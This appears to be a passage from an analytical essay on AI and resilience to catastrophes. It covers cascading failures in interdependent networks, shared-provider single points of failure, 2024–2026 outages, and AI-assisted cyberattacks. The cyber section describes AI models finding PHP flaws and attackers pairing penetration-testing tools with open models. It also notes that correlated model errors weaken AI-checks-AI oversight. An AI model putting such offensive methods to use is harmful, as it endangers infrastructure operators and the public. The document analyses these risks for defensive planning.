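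That is a substantial gain from the same number of tests, but better allocation can't make up for a very large shortage. In ALLFED's pandemic scenario, the United States could find only about a fifth of the respirators it needed, so even a perfect allocation would leave most vital workers without one. Good allocation might still save some services that an even split would lose. If two water plants each need 60 respirators to stay open and there are only 100, giving each plant 50 closes both, while giving one of them 60 keeps it running. AI could work this out for thousands of plants at once if the plants reported their needs honestly, though somebody would still have to decide which town loses its water.

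Coordination is harder because the obstacle delaying one organization is often in another's system. According to Bengio and colleagues, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights remained delayed because airline employees couldn't get to work by road or rail. An AI system with live data from all three networks might have shown that clearing one railway line would reduce the delays more than any work at the airports. This would require rival companies and agencies to share their data in advance, and someone to have the authority to act on the result.

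The argument that AI can help overwhelmed governments is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an office with 100 staff can process 2,000 emergency claims a day. A disaster triples the claims to 6,000 and keeps half the staff at home, so the backlog grows by 5,000 a day. If AI can settle the simplest 80% of claims, the remaining staff face 1,200 a day and can handle 1,000. They would manage fewer because the hard cases take longer, but people would wait days for help instead of months. Bengio and colleagues give no measurements of how well AI does this or helps with coordination, and the case for both uses is weaker than the case for warning and forecasting.

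### AI-assisted attackers

Attackers can use AI too. Bengio and colleagues point out that a tool for finding software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. Events in the autumn of 2026 offered some evidence for both sides of this argument.

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In August 2026, the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in it with help from an OpenAI model, during an audit OpenAI paid for. Weeks later, Google's security team Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one, using OpenAI and Google models. The flaws let a stranger run code on almost any server that used PHP (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). British and EU cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline until the fix arrived on 21 October, and many websites were down for up to two days.

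OpenAI called this a "Defender's Window", meaning that AI had let defenders find the flaws before criminals did. The defenders had a head start of about two months but used nearly all of it. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fix was released, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. Still, as of 26 October, SC Media UK could confirm successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers.

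Two teams found the same flaw within weeks of each other, which is also worrying. Calif used only models that anyone could buy and no special tools, so a capable criminal group could perhaps have done the same. But Calif thinks its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. If so, attackers need expertise as well as AI, at least for now.

A month later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining software built for testing an organisation's defences with cheap, openly available models. The resulting agents work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little to run. But they exploited only known weaknesses, good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks, and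 the agents generate so much network activity that they are easy to detect. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, so attacks may not remain this easy to prevent and detect.

David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technologists, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. One reason is probably that mistakes harm defenders more. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target's computers, whereas a defensive agent that shuts down the wrong machine in a hospital causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent.

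Over a longer period, defenders have an advantage because they can fix a flaw once for everybody. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Each fix permanently removes one way in, but only for organisations that install it, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. The transition is therefore likely to be hardest for organisations that can't update quickly, which may include utilities with old equipment.

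AI-assisted attacks are a poor argument against using AI for defence, whether AI turns out to help attackers or defenders more, because a water company that refuses to use AI will still face attackers who have it. They are a reason against connecting AI to the pumps, which gives an attacker something new to take over. Any estimate of AI's defensive benefits should also subtract the harm from attacks that the same progress makes possible.

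Defenders are less likely to have the long-run advantage in biology. A software fix can reach millions of servers within a day, while people have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology, and that AI may increase it. They also list defences that work earlier than a vaccine, such as screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

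### Unfamiliar conditions

AI systems may handle a global catastrophe badly because it would be unlike almost anything in their training data. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels from Google searches. A year later it missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues described the original version as part flu detector and part winter detector. Because flu normally comes in winter, the system had relied partly on searches that were merely seasonal, but the pandemic began in spring. This kind of failure is especially serious for a warning system, because it worked in ordinary years but failed when it was most needed.

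An AI model's inability to predict extreme events can be hard to notice, because its average accuracy may still look normal. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained an AI weather model called FourCastNet after removing all strong tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) from its training data, then tested it on Category 5 storms. The model forecast everyday weather about as well as before, but it couldn't forecast the Category 5 storms accurately.

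In the same experiment, however, the model kept some of its skill in an ocean region when the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data for that region only, apparently because it had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. Learning from other places helps AI with floods, storms and perhaps outbreaks that are new to a region, but not with a nuclear winter, which hasn't happened anywhere.

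A second reply is that AI can learn during the crisis. Eva worked in the first year of a new disease because it relied on the latest test results rather than records of earlier epidemics. Learning this way requires quick and accurate feedback, which Greece got by testing travellers every day. A system that must warn of an outbreak before the first case gets no such feedback.

The systems that failed were also specialised, and could only extend patterns in one kind of data. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI agents can now reason through a question much as a skilled human forecaster does. Such an agent could presumably identify a spring flu outbreak as unusual and look for an explanation. This seems the best reason to expect AI to perform better in the next unfamiliar crisis than Flu Trends did, but the 2026 forecasting contests were too short and ordinary to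 test this.

People also do badly in unfamiliar conditions, so the useful comparison is between people with AI and people without it. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Flu Trends with the health authorities' slower figures gave better estimates than either did alone. Keeping an older method running alongside the AI also helps because a sudden disagreement between the two can be a sign that conditions have changed. Bengio and colleagues list designs that keep a person involved as a way to maintain critical functions when AI fails. Both precautions cost money every year, even when there is no catastrophe, and both need people who can still do the work.

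## How failures spread through connected systems

An AI system that coordinates airports, roads and railways after a hurricane needs live connections to all three, and a failure in one could spread to the others through those connections. People have long disagreed about whether extra links make a system sturdier or more fragile, and one of the first mathematical answers came from ecology.

### How many links a system can bear

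Ecologists used to think that intricate ecosystems were stable because they were intricate. In 1972 the theorist Robert May showed that a system wired at random behaves in the opposite way. May considered a system at rest and asked whether it would return to rest after a tiny disturbance. Each part, left alone, settles back down at a rate of 1. Random links then let a change in one part push others up or down. A large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

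σ√(*nC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left-hand side is above 1. Here *n* is the number of parts, *C* is the share of possible links that exist, and σ is the typical strength of an interaction.

In a system with 100 parts and an interaction strength of 0.3, if a tenth of the possible links exist, the left-hand side is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, and the system is stable. If the share rises to 0.12, the left-hand side is 0.3 × √12, or about 1.04, and the system is unstable. The only difference is that each part is now affected by about twelve others instead of ten. These effects are random and partly cancel out, so their combined force grows with the square root of their number. Once that force exceeds the part's own tendency to settle down, small disturbances grow.

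A system's stability depends on how its links are arranged as well as how many there are. May pointed to computer experiments on systems of 12 parts with 15% of the possible links. Essentially none of the systems were stable when the links were scattered at random, but 35% were stable when about as many links were confined to three separate blocks of four parts.

*Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) treat May's result as a null model, a baseline for what happens when chance alone arranges the links. Real systems can differ greatly from this baseline. Jacquet et al. (2016) point out that complex ecosystems such as tropical forests and coral reefs are widespread, and their analysis of 116 food webs found no relationship between complexity and stability.

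One reason may be that species don't interact at random. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out how the limit changes with the type of interaction. More rabbits feed more foxes, which then eat the rabbits, so predation tends to correct a disturbance. In a mutualism, where each partner benefits the other, a decline in one causes a decline in the other, which then harms the first. In their simulations, with an interaction strength of 0.25 and a tenth of the possible links present, the largest system with at least an even chance of stability had 1,201 species if all the links were between predators and prey, 168 if they were random, and 41 if they were mutualistic.

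A power company and the data centre that runs its control software are mutualists in this sense, since each does worse when the other does. This is only a weak reason for concern, because the theorems describe small disturbances near equilibrium and a global catastrophe is a huge disturbance. Engineers can also choose which links to build and add safeguards that natural ecosystems never evolved.

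### Two networks that need each other

To study large shocks, physicists usually delete part of a network at random and see how much of the rest stays connected. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) does this with two networks that depend on each other. Its example is a set of power stations and the computers that control them, which run on the stations' power. Each node has one partner in the other network, and it works only if that partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

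Suppose some power stations fail. The computers paired with them fail too. The damage also cuts some intact stations off from the main cluster, so those stations and their paired computers stop working. The computer network has a different layout, so it breaks up in different places. Computers outside its main cluster stop working, which disables more power stations. Failures continue to pass between the two networks until they stop spreading or both networks have completely failed.

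A single random network keeps a main cluster as long as its surviving nodes average more than one link to other survivors. An interdependent pair of such networks needs an average of about 2.46. If nodes start with an average of four links, a single network keeps its main cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes, while the pair can lose only about 39%.

The pair also fails suddenly, whereas the main cluster in a single network shrinks gradually to nothing as damage increases. For the pair with four links per node, the equations imply that an initial loss of 38% leaves about 37% of the nodes working at the end, while a loss of 40% leaves none. Near the threshold, the two clusters are only just large enough to sustain each other. If they were any smaller, they would keep shrinking until no working nodes were left.

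Partway through, this collapse can look as though it is ending. After the 40% loss, the working share falls to 53%, 43%, 39%, 36% and then 34% in the first five steps. For the next several steps it drops by less than two percentage points at a time. Then the losses speed up again, and at the fifteenth step nothing works. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) note in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* that a small intervention during the slow stage could stop the cascade. Operators would have to recognise that the cascade was still under way.

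Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few very well-connected hubs, which helps a single network cope unusually well with random damage, becomes a weakness when two networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may rely on a node in the other that has hardly any links, and the hub fails when that node is cut off. A huge data centre that serves thousands of organisations through one vulnerable power connection would be in a similar position.

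The thresholds are exact for infinitely large random networks and closely match simulations of finite ones, but they are not measurements of any real power grid. Valdez and colleagues, who include two of the original model's creators, say the model can't be applied directly to a grid and its control system, an example the original paper used only as an illustration. A real grid doesn't need one main cluster, and splitting it into separate islands can be a good way to stop a blackout. Control systems also often have batteries, which can keep them running when the grid fails.

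Failures sometimes pass back and forth between real networks. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) describes how this happened in Italy's 2003 blackout. Power failures shut down switches in the communication network, and some substations then lost their control links and failed as well. This one case shows that the mechanism exists, but it is little evidence of how often the mechanism is the main cause of a blackout.

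### AI and the power grid

AI and infrastructure are coming to depend on each other. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment in December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communication networks. AI needs power and water for its data centres, and telecommunications to carry its output. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet; utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in.

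Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit of utilities' use of AI warned of a "growing dependency". The World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026) says AI and power systems depend on each other, but presents AI as a new source of resilience because it lets grids detect disruptions and respond in real time.

So far, AI probably depends more on the power grid than the grid depends on AI. A data centre that loses grid power stops once its batteries and generator fuel run out. If a grid lost its AI forecasts, it might waste fuel and need more power stations in reserve, but in most places people could still run it.

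A later version of the two-network model suggests that this imbalance is reassuring. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) let only some of the nodes in each network depend on the other. When the dependence was weak enough, failures still went back and forth, but the networks lost capacity gradually instead of all at once. If every node in one network depends on the other, and the two are equally well connected, sudden collapse becomes possible once more than about 21% of the nodes in the other network depend on the first. Applied loosely to AI and the grid, this means that every data centre could depend on the grid without making a sudden collapse possible, provided that no more than about a fifth of the grid needed AI. The 21% figure is not a safety limit for a real grid, but the model shows that weakening the dependence in one direction can be enough. That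 has to be the grid's dependence on AI, because AI can't run without electricity.

Geography can make interdependent networks more vulnerable. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) models two networks on flat lattices, where nodes connect only to their neighbours, which is closer to how power lines run. If a node in one network can depend on a node anywhere in the other, any amount of dependence between the networks makes the collapse sudden. A fully dependent pair collapses after losing about 17% of its nodes, compared with 41% for a single lattice.

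Valdez and colleagues report that failure becomes gradual again if partners are within about eight steps of each other on the lattice. With longer dependencies, a single hole above a certain size, such as one made by an earthquake, can spread until it destroys the whole system, however large the system is. This suggests that where an AI system runs may matter as much as how heavily a utility relies on it. A utility that relies on a model in a data centre a thousand kilometres away has a much longer dependency than one that runs a program on a computer inside the substation.

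### Links that carry help

In these models, links between the networks only spread failure, so adding links does harm. Real links also carry electricity, spare parts and warnings.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, built a more realistic model from data on Poland's power grid, which has 2,383 nodes, and connected it to a simulated communication network. They then disabled 5% of the nodes at random. When a line fails in a real grid, electricity reroutes and may overload another line far away. The communication network let a control centre detect these overloads and cut supply or demand before more lines failed.

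Korkali and colleagues tried three versions of their model. In the first, the communication equipment had perfectly reliable backup power. In the second, the equipment was more likely to fail where the local power cut was worse. In both, the grid did better as more of it was connected to the communication network, up to full connection. In the third, generators and customers lost power as soon as their communication node failed, and every added connection made the grid more vulnerable. The researchers consider this third version unrealistic because industry standards are meant to prevent such failures.

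Their result is strong evidence against treating every link as a danger, but it comes from a simulation in which the control centre chooses the best available action. An AI controller that misread the situation would do less good. The danger also depends on what happens when the link fails. A generator that keeps running at its last safe setting, or under a local operator, belongs in one of the first two versions. A utility that removes its manual controls because the AI is so reliable is moving towards the third.

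Links between networks can also limit failures by spreading load. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models networks in which each node holds some load and passes it to its neighbours when it exceeds its capacity. A second network can absorb some of the excess. In the model, raising the share of nodes with an outside link from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70%. Beyond that point, more links made large cascades more likely again, because cascades could enter more easily from the other network and the extra capacity let the whole system carry more load. Even at the level of linking that was best for one network, the two together could suffer larger cascades than before.

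Two power companies that each make sensible choices about connecting their grids may therefore leave their region worse off. Brummitt and colleagues also found that avoiding small cascades can make large ones more likely, much as putting out every small forest fire can lead to an enormous one. Their model only loosely resembles how electricity behaves, and they tested it on the layouts of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, which together had over 900 nodes but only eight links from one grid to the other.

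### Accidents and unexpected shocks

Evidence about real organisations is less clear-cut than these models. The sociologist Charles Perrow began *Normal Accidents* (1984) with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling.

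Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators can't understand at the time. Tight coupling leaves little time or slack to stop a failure in one part from reaching the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait a few days, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand.

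Organisations struggle to manage systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for quick, rehearsed obedience to a central plan. Perrow thought that an organisation couldn't do both well. AI might help, since it could check thousands of readings and still act in time. But *Resilience Meets Autonomy* counts cascading failures among the unfamiliar conditions that AI handles badly. And if AI leads a company to run its equipment faster and with smaller reserves, the company tightens the coupling that makes accidents dangerous.

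Perrow's evidence comes from case studies, mostly of failures. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are also complex and tightly coupled, and found that careful training and overlapping checks could keep serious accidents very rare. It is hard to refute Perrow's theory with such cases, because a system that has not had a serious accident may still have one. The theory is more convincing as a guide to where accidents are likely than as proof that they are inevitable.

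In work published from 1999 onwards, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle explained why systems that cope very well with ordinary trouble can still be fragile. They studied systems that people or evolution had tuned to particular hazards, and called them "robust, yet fragile". One of their examples was the Boeing 777, which copes with turbulence, ageing materials and changes of load, but could in principle be disabled by microscopic faults in a few of its computer chips.

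A simplified version of their forest-fire model shows how this happens. Suppose there are two equal forests, and 99% of lightning strikes hit the northern one. A manager has ten firebreaks, and each fire burns the whole section where it starts. If all ten breaks go in the north, they divide that forest into eleven equal sections, and the average fire burns 0.99 × 1/11 + 0.01 × 1, or 10% of a forest. Putting five in each forest would raise the average to 1/6, or 17%. If the climate then changes and 99% of the lightning strikes the south, the average fire burns 99% of a forest under the first plan, but still 17% under the equal split.

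The manager made no mistake, given the records. An AI system that places a grid's reserves based on decades of past faults would do the same thing better than people could. This reasoning holds for any design that trades protection against rare hazards for more protection against common ones, but how much protection real utilities have given up is an empirical question.

### The cost of complexity and the fragile world

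In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies also become more complex because complexity solves problems. They add officials, specialists, rules and infrastructure, all of which need upkeep. They usually start with the solutions that achieve the most for the least effort, so each further addition brings a smaller benefit. Eventually the extra complexity takes more resources than its benefits justify, and the society has few reserves left for an invasion or a bad harvest that it could once have survived. Collapse, by which Tainter meant a rapid loss of complexity, may then be a relief to the people who had to support that complexity.

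Rome was one of Tainter's main cases. Conquest paid for itself at first, but later emperors had to defend and administer a huge territory without new plunder. They raised taxes and put less and less silver in the coins. This is evidence about real societies, but historians give many other reasons for Rome's fall, and there is no agreed way to measure a society's complexity or the benefits of that complexity.

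AI could change Tainter's calculation in either direction. If AI greatly reduces the labor and resources needed for administration, design and maintenance, a society can support more complexity and still have reserves. But the society may then adopt arrangements it couldn't sustain without AI, such as a supply system with millions of daily adjustments. If the AI failed, people would have to run that more complex system without the savings AI had provided.

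In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim predicts that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. In the simplest version of his argument, a system needs all of its *N* parts, and each part independently fails with probability *F*, so the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F*)^*N*. If each part has a 1% chance of failing, a system of 10 parts fails about 10% of the time, and one of 100 parts fails about 63% of the time. Manheim contrasts an old family farm, which needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, with a modern one that needs satellites, chip factories and remote servers. If the servers went down, a farmer might be unable to run the irrigation.

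By the same arithmetic, new technology makes failure less likely if it adds alternatives. If a system needs only one of two parts, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. The effect of AI on a farm's resilience therefore depends on whether the farm needs it to operate or can use it as an alternative to its existing methods.

Manheim gives reasons to expect the former. Companies gain from efficiency immediately, and they scrap old equipment while the workers who understood it leave. A company can lose no more than it owns, however much its failure harms others, so it spends less on reliability than society would want. Moderate spending on reliability can even backfire, because when failures are rarer, a society builds more on top of a hidden weakness before anyone discovers it.

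Manheim acknowledges that the hypothesis assumes at least one vital system will keep trading resilience for efficiency, society will not become so rich that backups are cheap, and some weaknesses will remain hard to find. AI may undermine the last two assumptions, because it could make backups much cheaper and is already finding software flaws that people had missed. But the hypothesis is mainly about bad interactions between systems, such as a power grid, a water company and a telephone network, and these are harder to find than flaws in a single program.

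The word "indefinitely" also makes the prediction less informative than it sounds. Even a constant 0.1% annual chance of collapse adds up to a 63% chance over 1,000 years. Manheim's distinctive claim is that the annual chance rises, but no data show this for civilisation as a whole. Manheim also acknowledges that engineers designed computer networks to be very robust, though only against the faults they expected.

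Manheim argues that a failure becomes a collapse only if it sets off other failures in a chain or hits many systems at once. Batteries, islands and manual controls can interrupt a chain, but they help less when every system relies on the same component.

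## Shared models and providers as single points of failure

Suppose a hospital has three systems for ordering drugs, any one of which is enough, and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all three fail on the same day with probability 0.01³. That is one in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that hits all three, such as a bad update to a program they all run. The chance of losing all three on a given day becomes

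0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

or about once in three years. Almost all of that comes from the first term. Adding a fourth system would cut the independent figure to one in a hundred million, but with the shared cause the figure would stay at one in a thousand.

Nuclear engineers have used this calculation since the 1970s to decide how far to trust backup pumps and generators. They use the term beta for the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. The calculation is a simplification, because a shared cause may disable only two systems out of three. There is also no good measurement of beta for AI in vital services. But the calculation shows how a hospital can buy three systems and still have a single point of failure, a component whose loss alone stops everything.

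### A short list of suppliers

AI services share suppliers at several levels. Most run on rented cloud computers. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon had 29% of world cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated late that year that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the market for models that businesses build into their own software. The research firm TrendForce estimated that the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 70% of contract chip manufacturing revenue in mid-2025. TSMC makes AI chips for Nvidia and several of its competitors, and relies on a type of machine that only the Dutch company ASML sells. These market shares have probably changed since. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) adds that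 a few datasets dominate, as well as a few models.

The levels fail at very different speeds. A cloud failure can stop a service within seconds. If TSMC's factories closed, existing chips would keep working, and a shortage would develop over months as they wore out and demand grew.

Customers often can't see what their suppliers have in common. A business that kept ChatGPT's rival Claude as a backup could have lost both on 18 November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made the two services unreachable for many users for several hours.

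### Models that make the same mistakes

Models with different owners, running on different clouds, can still fail together by giving the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

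Some of this agreement may be harmless. A question can have one tempting wrong answer that would fool people too, and if the answer key is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The tests are good evidence that errors are not independent, but they predate the models of 2026 and are only weak evidence of how models would err together in a crisis.

People who work separately also make similar mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict, and as many as eight failed at once. So human teams also have a beta above zero. Thousands of organisations may replace staff who trained in different places with copies of a few AI models, which would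 raise beta.

Shared errors make second opinions less useful. Suppose three models each misjudge 10% of outbreak alarms, and officials follow the majority. If the models' errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three models share half of their errors and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. The vote still helps, but much less than officials might assume, and all three models agree on most of the remaining mistakes. An AI system that checks another system's alarms has the same problem if both use the same underlying model.

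### The corn blight of 1970

Farming offers a well-documented case of a shared weakness. Seed companies produce hybrid corn by crossing two varieties, and must stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. They used to pay large crews to pull off the tassels, which carry the pollen. During the 1950s and 1960s they switched to a trait called Texas cytoplasm, which prevents a plant from making working pollen. By 1970 about 85% of American corn had it.

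That year a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread from the South into the Midwest. It produced a toxin that was especially damaging to plants with Texas cytoplasm. The country lost about 15% of its corn crop, worth roughly $1 billion at the time, and some southern farmers lost more than half of theirs. Biologists later traced the plants' sensitivity to the toxin to the same gene that caused the labour-saving sterility.

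Farmers had planted many corn hybrids, which differed in most of their genes but shared this one trait. Ecologists use "response diversity" to mean variety in how components that do the same job react to the same shock. Despite its genetic variety, the corn crop had very little response diversity to this fungus. A hundred AI products from a hundred companies might have the same weakness if they all use one model.

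The recovery was quick. Seed companies went back to removing tassels and grew extra seed over the winter in warmer places. The national average yield fell from 86 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72 in 1970, then rose to 88 in 1971, helped by better weather. The recovery was possible because breeders still had seed without the trait and crews could still remove tassels.

The comparison between software and plants suits attacks better than accidents. A fungus that can infect the most common type of plant has the most food, so a widespread trait favors the diseases that can exploit it. Criminals likewise gain most from flaws in the most popular software. Popularity doesn't make accidental bugs more likely in the same way, although it does make them more damaging.

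### Three outages in 2024 and 2025

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its protective software. The update made the software look for a 21st piece of data where there were only 20, and the computers crashed. Spare computers were no help if they ran the same software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, so recovery took days and in some places more than a week. Less than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, but CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

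The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 began with two copies of a program that keeps internet addresses up to date. One copy was running late and installed an old list of addresses for an important database. The other then deleted the list because it was old, leaving the database with no address. The automatic system couldn't correct this, so engineers had to do it by hand. They restored the database in under three hours, but other services had built up backlogs, and the disruption lasted about 15 hours. The fault was in northern Virginia, but it also affected British banks and the British tax authority's website. The monitoring site Downdetector received more than 17 million complaints about over 3,500 companies.

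The third case, unlike the first two, involved an AI model. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to treat dark lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the taxis sometimes asked Waymo staff to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out, these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and taxis sat waiting in the road. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

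Sherwin (2026), an essayist on technology, describes the city's traffic as "immobilized" and blames dependencies on infrastructure that nobody could see. That seems too strong, since the blackout itself caused much of the congestion. The example is still useful because each driverless taxi behaved sensibly. Requesting help works well for a single taxi but poorly when hundreds need it at once. Human drivers also slow down when traffic lights are out, but they don't all need an answer from the same office.

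### The American disruptions of November 2026

Several large American systems failed within a week in November 2026. The first was Microsoft 365, which many organisations use for email and documents. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* says the outage lasted almost a full day and varied in severity from place to place. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a hidden defect in Windows that appeared only under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved traffic from its Teams service onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The servers could normally have handled all three. The failure also affected Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and its security software, Defender, so customers lost some of the tools they might have used to deal with it.

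The next afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. A contractor had switched on a new router in Arkansas while replacing copper wire with fibre. The network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, which overwhelmed older equipment. *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (Funk, 2026) reports that radar and radio signals became unreliable on both the primary and the backup lines, at times across 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. This is a textbook common-cause failure because the same flood of messages reached both sets of lines.

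According to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026), the contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the FAA's chief told Congress that the installation was bad and the fibre line flawed. Both accounts may be right. Airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights that day, but the FAA did not attribute all of them to the ground stop, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

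Days later, a failure at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, also delayed online services at other banks. Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Apple and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages that week too.

There is no evidence that an AI system's failure caused any of these outages, though many people blamed AI, and officials say the outages were not a coordinated attack. The more serious claim is that AI now finds software flaws so quickly that companies rush out patches without testing them properly, and that these patches caused the outages. The first part of this claim is well supported. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites a count of more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft had dealt with that month, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025. One security executive told Reuters that companies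 now install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing.

Evidence that this caused the outages is much weaker. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages. The strongest version of the claim, in Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026), relies on a Washington Sun story about what bank executives and the NSA had told Congress. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) found that the story was based on three anonymous sources and that official explanations contradicted it.

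The published causes of the two best-documented failures, at Microsoft and the FAA, don't involve AI or a rushed security patch. The other explanations are vague. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes JPMorgan blaming a "software bug" and Apple an internal update, and either could mean a bad patch or something unrelated. So it is plausible that AI contributed indirectly to some of the outages, but nobody has established that it did.

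Commentators also disagree about whether the outages had anything in common. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, think the most likely explanation is that the unintended consequences of powerful AI are arriving all at once, though they also list ordinary updates to old equipment as a cause. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, quotes the journalist John Herrman, who thinks the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". With thousands of important systems in the country, a few bad weeks are bound to happen by chance.

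Even so, the mechanism in the patching theory is worth watching. If AI reveals hundreds of flaws in widely used software in one month, thousands of organisations have to change their systems that month. The failures caused by those changes then happen close together, even if the organisations use different AI tools or none. Leaving the flaws unpatched would expose the same organisations to the same attackers. A security specialist whom Forlini interviewed compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, and hopes the number of patches will fall once companies have fixed the underlying problems.

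### Weaknesses in shared mathematics

Organisations that use different clouds, models and chips may still rely on the same encryption. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They did not name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

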